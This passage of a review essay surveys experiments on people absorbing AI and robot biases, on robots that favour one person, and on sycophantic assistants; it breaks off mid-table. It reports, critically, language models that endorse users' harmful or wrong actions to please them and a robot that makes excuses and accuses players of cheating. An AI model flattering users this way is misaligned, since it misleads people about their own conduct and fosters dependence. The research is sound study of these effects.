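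One hundred people looked at sets of six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then viewed 100 screens, each showing three Stable Diffusion images for 1.5 seconds, while the other half viewed abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task. The group that saw the generated images picked White men 32 percent of the time before seeing them and 38 percent after. The other group went from 28 to 27 percent, and the difference between the groups was significant.

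This is closer to everyday life than judging dots, because people often glance at generated images without asking an AI for anything. But it's weaker evidence of a learned error, because the question has no definitive right answer, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants also knew that the images were supposed to show financial managers and answered a question about financial managers immediately afterwards, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose. A follow-up with a slightly different task had a similar result.

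### After the machine is gone

In all these experiments except the one with images, the machine was still present, even when people answered before it did. Vicente and Matute (2023) removed it in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*.

Participants imagined diagnosing a made-up disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells and negative if it had more light ones. The rule was reversed for the other half. Everyone had to pass a practice test first. A supposed AI system then labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". It was right on 50 of 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones.

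The first of three experiments tested only whether people copied the AI's bias. Among 169 psychology students, those who had the AI's help got an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, everyone went on to classify 25 more samples without help. In the third, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it.

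In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) later gave the same task to 86 first- and third-year medical students. Half classified the first 60 samples with the AI's help, and then everyone classified 25 more alone. The table shows error rates on the type of sample the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, alone | People who hadn't used the AI |
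|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2025, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1%, then 1% |

People who had used the AI kept making its error after it was removed, about half to nine-tenths as often as when they were using it. They made almost no errors on other samples.

Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's bias. In the third experiment, people who started without the AI got 7 percent of the critical samples wrong, then 37 percent once they had it. Many gave up correct answers even though they had just shown they could do the task.

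### Slow to take over, or trained?

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and needed time to start again. Or they may have learned a new way of classifying samples from the AI's labels.

The pattern of errors suggests that users learned the AI's bias rather than just being inattentive. Inattentive users should also have made mistakes on samples with 60 percent dark cells, which are just as close to an even split. In the unaided part of the second experiment, former AI users got only 2 percent of those samples wrong.

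Users may have learned the wrong cutoff from the AI. In the version of the task where a dark majority is positive, the AI labelled samples with 40 percent or more dark cells as positive and those with 30 percent or less as negative. These labels are consistent with a cutoff between 30 and 40 percent instead of at 50. A user who adopted that cutoff would keep misclassifying the 40 percent samples and get all the others right.

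She would also call a sample positive if it was exactly half dark and half light. The researchers included five such samples in the unaided phase. The AI had never labelled a sample of this kind, and the rule did not cover them. Medical students who had used the AI classified 76 percent of these samples in the direction of its bias, while the other students classified 39 percent that way. The two online experiments found smaller differences in the same direction. A shifted cutoff alone would explain this effect, which Vicente and colleagues call generalization of the bias.

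Some users probably took on much more of the bias than others, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, the average error rate in the unaided phase was 18 percent, with a standard deviation of 31 points. If everyone had had the same 18 percent chance of error on each of five samples, the standard deviation would have been about 17 points.

### Noticing errors is not enough

In the second experiment, 58 percent of the AI's users reported noticing that it made mistakes, as did about 81 percent of participants in the third. But people who know that a machine is sometimes wrong may still not know which of their own answers to doubt.

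In most of these experiments, the people who made the AI's error most often also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. Among the medical students, the correlation between errors with the AI and its perceived helpfulness was 0.74. Trust may have led people to follow the AI. Following it could also have increased their trust, because nobody told them the right answers and they had fewer disagreements with the AI to make them doubt it. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and it was absent from the third experiment in 2023.

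After working with the faulty system, the medical students trusted medical AI in general no less than students who had worked alone did. This fits what happened to people who got no feedback from a wrong adviser, and it means that people can't rely on a drop in trust as a sign that a bias has spread.

### How much a made-up disease can tell us

Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, said in Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* that the 2023 experiments were almost flawless as psychology but had very limited implications for physicians, because they didn't involve trained professionals or approved software. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology agreed and said that the premise didn't match medical imaging.

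The study of medical students addresses only a small part of this objection. The students may have taken the task more seriously than other participants, but it required no medical knowledge, and their average age was under 20. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of images with confirmed diagnoses, so a few dozen labels from a machine might not change how she reads images.

The AI also got only 83 percent of the samples right, while students working without it got about 99 percent, so it would make no sense to buy such a system for its accuracy. Vicente and Matute reply, in later work, that organizations also introduce AI to save time or cut staff, and that people may follow a machine to avoid blame even when they know better. They and their colleagues also argue that the effect could be stronger in difficult tasks, where errors are harder to see. That seems likely for beginners,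 who have little else to go on. It's an open question for experts, although a case study describes clinicians whose decisions changed after they had worked with a prediction model.

### Do warnings help?

If people learn a bias because they trust the machine too much, telling them beforehand that it makes errors might protect them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with the same tissue task.

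In the first experiment, some students read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 percent were correct, and a third group read neither. The true error rate was 17 percent. In the second and third experiments, some adults recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and others did not. The third experiment also had a group who read the warning but got no help from the AI. The table again shows error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

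| Experiment | Message | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | none | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | none | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2 | general warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | none | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | general warning, no AI at any time | 4% | 6% |

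The warned groups made fewer errors in every comparison, but the statistical evidence is less consistent than it appears from the table. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group with no message only during the second half of the work with the AI. The groups did not differ significantly once they were working alone. Results also did not differ significantly between the two ways of stating the same error rate, so the advice to state the error rate rather than the accuracy is based on a trend that was not statistically significant.

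The general warning had a clear overall effect in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Afterwards, unwarned users made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, and warned users did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced carry-over. But testing that requires comparing warned users directly with unwarned users, and those two groups did not differ significantly.

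Judging by the three experiments together, a warning probably helps somewhat but doesn't remove the problem. In the third experiment, warned users still got about a third of the critical samples wrong with the AI, while people working without the AI got almost all of them right. Warnings also had no significant effect on how people classified the evenly split samples, so some of the learned cutoff may have survived even in people who made fewer errors.

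These messages may have been weak because they didn't tell people where the AI went wrong. The students in the first experiment who got no message estimated its error rate at 22 percent, closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate, but they followed its bad advice the most. They didn't know that the errors all fell on one kind of sample. In the sonar experiment by Knocton and colleagues, people who knew the aid's false-alarm rate largely avoided taking on its bias, whereas people who didn't know it shifted their thresholds in the same direction as the aid's. None of the three experiments tried a similarly specific warning, such as telling people that the AI is unreliable when a tissue sample is close to an even split.

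A warning can also make people ignore good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. Their own experiments could hardly have detected this effect, because participants who rejected correct advice could still get the answer right by looking for themselves. In a task where people need the machine, the same warning could do more harm than good.

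### Learning from a machine that is right

The medical students also gave some evidence that the effect of good advice carries over. On samples that the AI had labelled correctly, students who had used it made almost no errors when working alone, while the other students got about 2 percent wrong. Vicente and colleagues describe this as a small training effect. The evidence for it may be weaker than it looks, because their test seems to treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. The 25-point difference on the critical samples is large enough to hold up despite this problem, but the 2-point difference may not be.

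The dot task is better evidence. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the accurate algorithm. Their average error fell by 3.6 points, and it kept falling from block to block. Vicente and colleagues also cite an analysis of Go by Shin and colleagues, who found that human players made more accurate and more creative moves after the program AlphaGo appeared.

Whether learning from a machine is good for people thus depends on the mix of cases. Among the medical students, former AI users did worse overall. Of the 20 unaided samples with a right answer, five were critical, the type the machine always got wrong. Former AI users got about 1.3 of those five wrong and almost none of the rest, while the other students got about 0.35 wrong in total. If one in a hundred samples had been critical instead of one in four, and the small gain on the others was real, the former AI users would have made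 fewer errors overall. But they would still have misdiagnosed about a quarter of the critical cases, and an average across all cases would have hidden this.

### How long it lasts

In the carry-over experiments, participants began the unaided phase as soon as the AI was turned off. The online versions from 2026 took about 13 or 14 minutes in total. When Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that a biased AI can influence people "in the long term", they meant that the influence continued after people stopped using the AI, which they observed for a few minutes at most. Glickman and Sharot say they don't know whether the bias lasts.

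Two findings suggest that some of the bias users take on will fade. In the face task, people's initial bias toward "more sad" shrank on its own over the first few blocks, before they met any partner. In the 2026 experiments, errors fell noticeably once the AI was off in five of the six groups of warned or unwarned AI users.

 (This counts the second experiment as one group, since neither its warned nor its unwarned users improved much.)

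The four-week study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes closest to a delayed test, though it examined AI help in general rather than a biased machine. In each session, people judged whether items were true or false before, during and after getting help from an AI. Their accuracy right after losing the help got worse from week to week, but their accuracy at the start of each session did not decline in the same way, so they seem to have partly recovered between sessions. They also did not become lastingly better at judging items alone.

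If a learned bias behaves like this, a test given right after the machine is switched off will overstate how much of the bias remains a week later. But someone who uses the machine every day may not get a week to recover. The worker at the recycling plant could lose some of her robot's bias over a weekend and pick it up again on Monday.

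## Robots built with human-like biases and robots that favour one person

Biswas and Murray, two roboticists at the University of Lincoln in England, built biases into robots on purpose. They thought people struggle to relate to a robot that never forgets, brags or misreads a mood, and that one with these failings would make a better long-term companion. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases and Imperfectness in Long-term Robot-Human Interactions* describes three years of this work, with five biases and three robots. People rated the biased versions higher in every experiment.

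### Five biases in three robots

ERWIN is a robot head about 40 centimetres tall that can look happy, sad, surprised, angry or afraid. Thirty people met it three times, at least a week apart, while a hidden operator controlled it. At the first meeting it asked for their names, hobbies and favourite colours. At one later meeting it recalled these facts correctly, and at the other it showed misattribution, which means remembering something but getting its source wrong. It greeted people by the wrong name, told them they had given that name last time, and then suggested it must have met someone who looked like them. Half the people had the misattribution meeting before the one with correct recall.

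People then answered 11 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The biased version averaged 8.0 per question and the accurate one 4.3.

The second robot, MyKeepon, is a dancing toy that makes noises but can't speak. Its bias was the empathy gap, a failure to understand a feeling one doesn't currently share, as when an angry person can't imagine being happy. The unbiased version jumped as many times as a person clapped. The biased one jumped the wrong number of times, acted overjoyed or miserable, and sometimes stopped responding. Thirty people met both versions, and the analysis covers 28 of them.

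The biased version led by 3 points in total over 14 questions, or about 0.2 points per question on a ten-point scale, although Biswas and Murray describe the lead as about 2 points per question. The order of the meetings is unclear, because they say in one place that it varied and in another that the unbiased version came first.

MARC, a 3D-printed humanoid, talked with people for eight to ten minutes at a time. One version got personal facts wrong, as ERWIN had. Another was cheerful or gloomy regardless of what the person said. A third showed the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate their skill. The robot asked about someone's favourite music, said it was no good, recommended something else, and admitted only after an argument that it might be wrong.

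Thirty people met all three versions and an unbiased one. Another 40 people each met only one of these four versions, three times, with at least a week between meetings. The table shows this second group's average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, with ten people per version.

| Version of MARC | Comfort | Liking of the experience | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Misattribution | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
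| Empathy gap | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Dunning-Kruger | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

MARC later played rock-paper-scissors with 45 other people, 15 per version, again at three meetings. A self-serving version bragged when it won and made excuses when it lost, saying it hadn't been ready, something had got into its eye, or the other player had cheated. This bias is the most clearly one-sided of the five. The self-serving version scored higher than the unbiased one by 1.4 points for comfort, 1.0 for rapport, 0.8 for liking of the experience and 0.4 for pleasure. The last version joked about winning and losing, which Biswas and Murray based on the humour effect, people's tendency to remember funny things better. This version also scored higher than the unbiased one.

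### Was it the bias or the conversation?

These experiments measured how much people liked the robots, not how much they trusted them. Participants reported how comfortable they felt, whether they would come back and how close they felt to the robot. One question about ERWIN was how often it had made them chuckle, which favours a robot that gets names wrong. Someone can enjoy arguing with MARC about music and still not trust it to remind them to take their pills. Liking a robot might affect trust later, if it builds the goodwill that de Visser and colleagues call relationship equity, but nobody tested this.

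It's also doubtful that the biases themselves made the robots likeable. In Biswas and Murray's *Can Cognitive biases in Robots make more ‘Likeable’ Human-Robot Interactions*, the unbiased MARC mostly answered people with "Okay" or "That is great" and moved on to the next topic. The biased versions gave an opinion, waited for a reply and could continue the discussion. This difference may explain why people called the unbiased robot "very mechanical".

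Several results suggest that much of the biased robots' advantage came from livelier conversation. The joking version of MARC did better than the unbiased one, although joking isn't an error. Among the 30 people who met every version, the empathy-gap robot, which barely talked in its gloomy state, had a total score of 42, compared with 47 for each of the other biased versions and 37 for the unbiased one. MyKeepon's bias, which couldn't add any conversation, raised ratings by only 0.2 points, compared with 3.7 for ERWIN's. These comparisons are rough, because the robots differed in many other ways.

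A robot can also gain people's trust by being responsive, without a deliberately built-in bias. In a 24-person experiment reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a responsive robot scored 16 points higher than a control robot on one trust scale and 14 points higher on another.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and attentiveness separately in a study of 80 people. When the robot was competent, 72 percent of those who met the attentive version expressed high trust in its judgement, compared with 68 percent of those who met the inattentive one. Errors did not endear the robot to participants, one of whom said, "Once it got it wrong, I lost all confidence in it". But the paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests that attentiveness could make up for some of the lost trust.

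A fairer test of MARC would use an unbiased version that talks just as much. It could greet a returning visitor by her correct name, remember that she likes football and offer an opinion about last night's match. If people still preferred the robot that got names wrong, that would be good evidence that the bias is valuable.

### Does the preference last?

People "initially warmed" to the biased MARC, according to the abstract of *The Effects of Cognitive Biases in Long-Term Human-Robot Interactions* (Biswas and Murray, 2016), and "initially liked" it, according to a later abstract. "Initially" is accurate because the three ten-minute meetings gave them only half an hour of contact.

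Within that half hour, the self-serving robot's lead over the unbiased robot in the rock-paper-scissors experiment grew from 1.6 points to 5.6. Ratings of both robots fell between the first meeting and later on, from 23.3 to 20.3 for the self-serving robot and from 21.8 to 14.8 for the unbiased one.

Both robots were new to people at the first meeting, so initial excitement alone doesn't explain why the gap widened. But the unbiased robot kept giving the same brief replies, while the self-serving one accused people of cheating at the second and third meetings. The self-serving robot's advantage may have come from still having something new to say. If so, that advantage could disappear once people had heard all its excuses.

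Repetition also changed how people understood the bias. At first they thought MARC, or its operator, really hadn't been ready. When the excuses continued, they recognized a pattern and found it entertaining. They might have found it less entertaining if MARC had been blaming them for mistakes at work.

In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), Paetzel and colleagues studied how quickly such impressions settle. Forty-nine people played a geography game with a robot in three sessions, three to ten days apart. Their view of its competence stabilized fastest, while their sense of threat from it fluctuated most. Differences between more and less human-like robots persisted across the sessions. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, reports that part of people's impression formed within the first two minutes and then remained stable. It notes that the participants were mostly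 students in Sweden and that the result may not apply to longer use.

If people judge competence this early, they may make up their minds before they see a bias that appears only in rare cases. But they can still change their minds, as people did when the cat-feeding robot began to fail.

Some impressions also change during the first encounter. In *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), students thought a humanoid robot more pleasant and less creepy after talking with it once. Both this result and that of the geography experiment are consistent with an impression that forms in the first conversation and then settles.

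More contact doesn't necessarily bring people closer to a robot, either. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), most measures of people's relationship with a robot did not change significantly between the first and second sessions, and the one that did rose by less than 5 percent. The researchers suspect that the second session was too repetitive. Repetition may also have been the problem with the unbiased MARC.

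### Robots that share things unequally

MARC's self-serving bias favoured the robot itself. A robot that works with several people can instead favour one of them, and the others may see this happen.

In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm hand out wooden blocks to pairs of people building a tower together. Although the arm had no face or voice, the way it divided the blocks affected how the 124 participants perceived performance and how teammates got along.

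A robot may divide things unequally because it is trying to get the best result. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, studied an algorithm that decides which of two people takes the next turn in a shared game of Tetris. For each player $i$ it computes

$\bar{r}_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}}$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the player's average score so far, $n_i$ is the number of turns they have had and $T$ is the total number of turns in the game. The player with the higher value goes next. The second term gives a bonus to someone who has had few turns, in case their early scores were bad luck. Over a long game, though, the weaker player hardly gets to play.

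To prevent this, the researchers guaranteed each player a minimum share of turns. With a 25 percent minimum, each cycle of four turns reserved one for each player and gave the other two to whoever had the higher value, so the stronger player could get up to 75 percent. With a 33 percent minimum, the limit was 67 percent, and with a 50 percent minimum, the players alternated.

In the experiment, 282 people played online in pairs for 30 turns of seven pieces each. Weaker players trusted the system more when their minimum share was 33 percent than when it was 25 percent. Trust at 50 percent did not differ significantly from trust at 25 percent. The evidence is fairly weak, since by the reported statistics, differences this large among the three groups would arise by chance about one time in 22.

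Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimum shares. Some players thought it reasonable for the better player to get more turns but could still dislike it. One said, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

Dividing turns more fairly did not significantly change team scores. Weaker players seemed to do worse per turn when they got fewer turns, perhaps because they made less effort. This may have cancelled out the benefit of giving the better player more turns.

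*The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a later Tetris experiment in which 232 people got fewer turns than their partner, the same number, or more. The researchers presented the allocator as either a human or an AI. Teams with equal turns scored worse on average than teams with unequal turns, according to Bowyer in *AI in Tetris Game Alters Player Perception and Performance*. Claure's explanation is that a player who gets most of the turns also gets more practice.

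People who received fewer turns performed worse and thought the allocation was less fair. They also felt more distant from both the allocator and their partner, although the partner had not made the decision. Whether the allocator was an AI affected how dominant the favoured players thought their partner was, but the direction of this effect differs between the paper's abstract and its introduction.

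### How favoured and disfavoured people judge the robot

The Tetris allocators had no bodies, but *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) used physical robots in an experiment with 40 people. Each person played three two-minute games of Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter and earned a dollar for each win. A small humanoid robot, Nao, helped by shooting aliens on either player's side of the screen. In the first game, it helped both players equally. In each of the other two, it helped only one player for either the first or last minute and both equally for the other minute. Nao always favoured the person for half the participants and Shutter for the other half.

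People rated the equal game 3.5 out of 5 for fairness and the unequal games 1.6, whether the favouritism came early or late. Across all three games, the favoured people's ratings were not significantly higher than the others' (2.5 versus 2.0). The favoured people could tell that Nao was helping them more, but bias made up 11 percent of their explanations for its choices, compared with 23 percent among people who saw it help Shutter.

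People also trusted Nao's performance more when it favoured them (5.0 versus 4.4), even though it did the same job whichever player it favoured. They trusted its morals less after unequal games than after the equal one, but many thought moral questions didn't apply to a robot. Favoured people chose "does not apply" for 50 percent of these questions, and disfavoured people for 33 percent. People who benefit from a robot's bias may therefore be less likely to object to it.

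Claure and colleagues say that perceptions of fairness did not seem to recover after early favouritism. When people reviewed a video of that game, their fairness ratings fell from 2.9 at the start to 1.9 halfway through, and were 2.2 at the end, after a minute of equal help. The final rating did not differ significantly from either earlier rating, so the experiment can't show whether ratings partly recovered. People were also rating the whole game up to that point, and a minute of equal help doesn't cancel an earlier advantage, so a low final rating could be accurate.

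All these allocation experiments took place in a single sitting. Claure and colleagues called for longer experiments in 2024, but no study with results from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed favoured and disfavoured people as they returned to the same robot over several sessions. We therefore don't know whether disfavoured people get used to the treatment, stop cooperating or begin to resent their teammate.

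Unequal practice could also widen the original difference in skill over time. After 40 games of 30 turns, a Tetris player given a quarter of the turns would have had 300, and her partner 900. If her partner improved more as a result, the scores would seem to justify giving him even more turns.

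## Dependence on assistants that are biased toward agreeing with the user

In the Space Invaders experiment, the people the helper robot favoured were less likely to attribute its choices to bias. A sycophantic assistant favours whoever is talking to it, so almost all its users are in the same position as those people.

The worker at the recycling plant has a reason to learn her robot's bias, because someone has to pull the clear bottles it missorts out of the glass. If she tells an assistant that she snapped at a colleague and it says she was right to, nothing visibly goes wrong and she feels better. The colleague could have pointed out the error but isn't in the conversation.

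### How agreement raises confidence

Researchers worry about a loop. A user states a view, the assistant affirms it, she becomes surer of the view and fonder of the assistant, and she returns with her next problem. She doesn't have to be foolish for this to happen. By the standard rule for updating beliefs, her odds of being right after the assistant agrees should be

$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{agrees if she is right})}{P(\text{agrees if she is wrong})}$

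Suppose a user thinks she is as likely to be right as wrong, and expects the assistant to act like a candid adviser who would side with her 80 percent of the time when she is right and 40 percent when she is wrong. Each agreement doubles her odds, so after three independent ones she is 89 percent sure. But if the assistant always sides with her, its agreement is equally likely whether she is right or wrong, and she should still be at 50 percent. She has misjudged the assistant, and she can't discover this by asking it more questions, because it will agree with her on those too.

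*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a sycophantic assistant may say nothing false but select examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of examples typical of the world. A user who reasons perfectly from such examples becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out a rule behind sequences of numbers. Among 105 people who had a GPT model with no special instructions, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. Individual changes varied widely (the standard deviation was 22.7), so many people must have become less confident.

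Some users notice when an assistant flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from ChatGPT users. Some concluded that praise from a system that praises everything was worthless, and a few lost motivation when they realized that their confidence in their work rested on flattery. Others recognized the validation and valued it, comparing it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy.

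### One conversation about a quarrel

The best-known evidence on sycophancy in personal advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39 percent of the time. The models did so 48 percent more, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. The models also sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. When given descriptions of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed them 47 percent of the time.

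In one of the exchanges, quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "No" and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

For the general requests and the harmful actions, the percentages cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to general requests did so. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when they count the remaining answers in other ways. They tested the models between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the rates describe an older generation of assistants.

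Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum, read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's ratings compared with the critical one, on a 1-to-7 scale.

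| Experiment | How right people felt they were | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair here means apologizing, acting to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Of the people who had read criticism, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an endorsement. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either rating. People trusted a reply less when they believed that an AI rather than a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

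After the live chat, people rated the sycophantic assistant's answers 9 percent higher in quality than the critical one's. They trusted its competence 8 percent more and its morals 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. People called the two assistants "objective" or "fair" about equally often. This matters because the endorsement had more effect on people who thought its author was objective.

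The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. Being told that they behaved unacceptably could make people feel less right and more willing to apologize, so some of each difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The word "dependence" in the title is also too strong for evidence from a single conversation. The researchers measured whether people intended to come back, which people can do without being dependent.

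### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) partly fills both gaps. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and a challenging one that questioned the user's views. The model's ordinary answers already tended to side with the user, so the researchers had to run the neutral assistant's answers through it a second time to remove validating language.

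In the main experiment, 1,364 American adults were in one of these three groups or a group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The topics all involved actions that might be unwise, so that agreement could do some harm.

Everyone with an assistant rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to it and to close friends and family. People were still more inclined to turn to friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller (out of 7) in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social life (5.51 compared with 5.70), but did not spend significantly less time with other people.

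Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction was lower because people compared their friends with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the assistant than by the people in their lives, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13. Friends may seem less satisfying when people feel almost as well understood by an assistant that requires no effort. An experiment with 592 other people is consistent with this explanation. After one conversation with the sycophantic assistant, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and felt less need to discuss it further.

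These effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the satisfaction result compares two assistants, it doesn't show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The two groups didn't differ significantly on several other measures, including intellectual humility, how understood people felt by other humans, and whether they rated themselves above the average person.

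In another null result, a study of 1,099 people by Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation about a conflict with another person didn't make people blame that person more or consider their perspective less when the assistant was sycophantic rather than neutral. This doesn't contradict the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is different from feeling right oneself. But it makes it more likely that the critical assistant produced a good part of the effect they found.

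If the loop were accelerating, the effects should have grown from week to week. People did feel increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But the shift in whom they wanted to ask for advice appeared early and then stayed about the same, and they did not grow more certain of their views over the sessions. The trial couldn't test the loop's last step because participants had to return on a fixed schedule.

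A separate experiment comes closest to testing that step. In it, 500 people briefly tried all three assistants, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic one. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. So letting users choose an assistant's personality probably won't protect them from sycophancy, since many will choose the sycophantic one.

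### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

People who depend on something, rather than just enjoy it, should keep wanting it even as they like it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how much a model tried to befriend its user through humour, displays of emotion, stories about itself and signs of interest in the relationship. Befriending users differs from agreeing with them, though both make an assistant pleasant to talk to.

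The researchers added a steering vector, a fixed pattern, to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. A multiplier set the vector's strength, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (intensely friendly). Participants talked with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more so. Yet people with a friendly version were sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one, by 6 points on average over the month. Their sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the assistant. They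 were also 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Among another 1,506 people who had a single conversation at the start of the month, friendliness made no significant difference to that interest a month later.

Attachment was strongest at a multiplier of 0.5 and weaker at full strength, where the friendliness seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

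At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44 percent did. On average, about the same share said goodbye to the friendly and cold versions. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, but they were not randomly assigned to these two groups.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and their wanting (measured as sadness at separation) rose or fell over the month. In 23 percent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. One more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had friendly conversations about personal matters instead of cold ones about politics. Because everyone had to fall into one of the four groups, even a slight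 rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking could put someone in this one, so being in it is far from a clinical diagnosis.

The month of conversations otherwise did participants little good or harm. Friendly versions of the assistant improved mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations), but they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. The difference arose because the politics group improved.

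The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues had different results on whether people feel better understood over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, that feeling declined in every condition, and fastest with the friendliest versions. People may keep feeling understood for longer when a model affirms what they have just said than when it talks about its own feelings, but the trials also used different models and questions.

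### Heavy users are lonelier, but why?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants were required to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but average use ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28.

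The first three rows of the table compare conditions that the researchers assigned. The last row shows how the outcomes varied with the time people chose to spend. The numbers are regression coefficients, and a positive coefficient means a worse outcome. The sizes of the coefficients in the last row can't be compared with those in the other rows.

| | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
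|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
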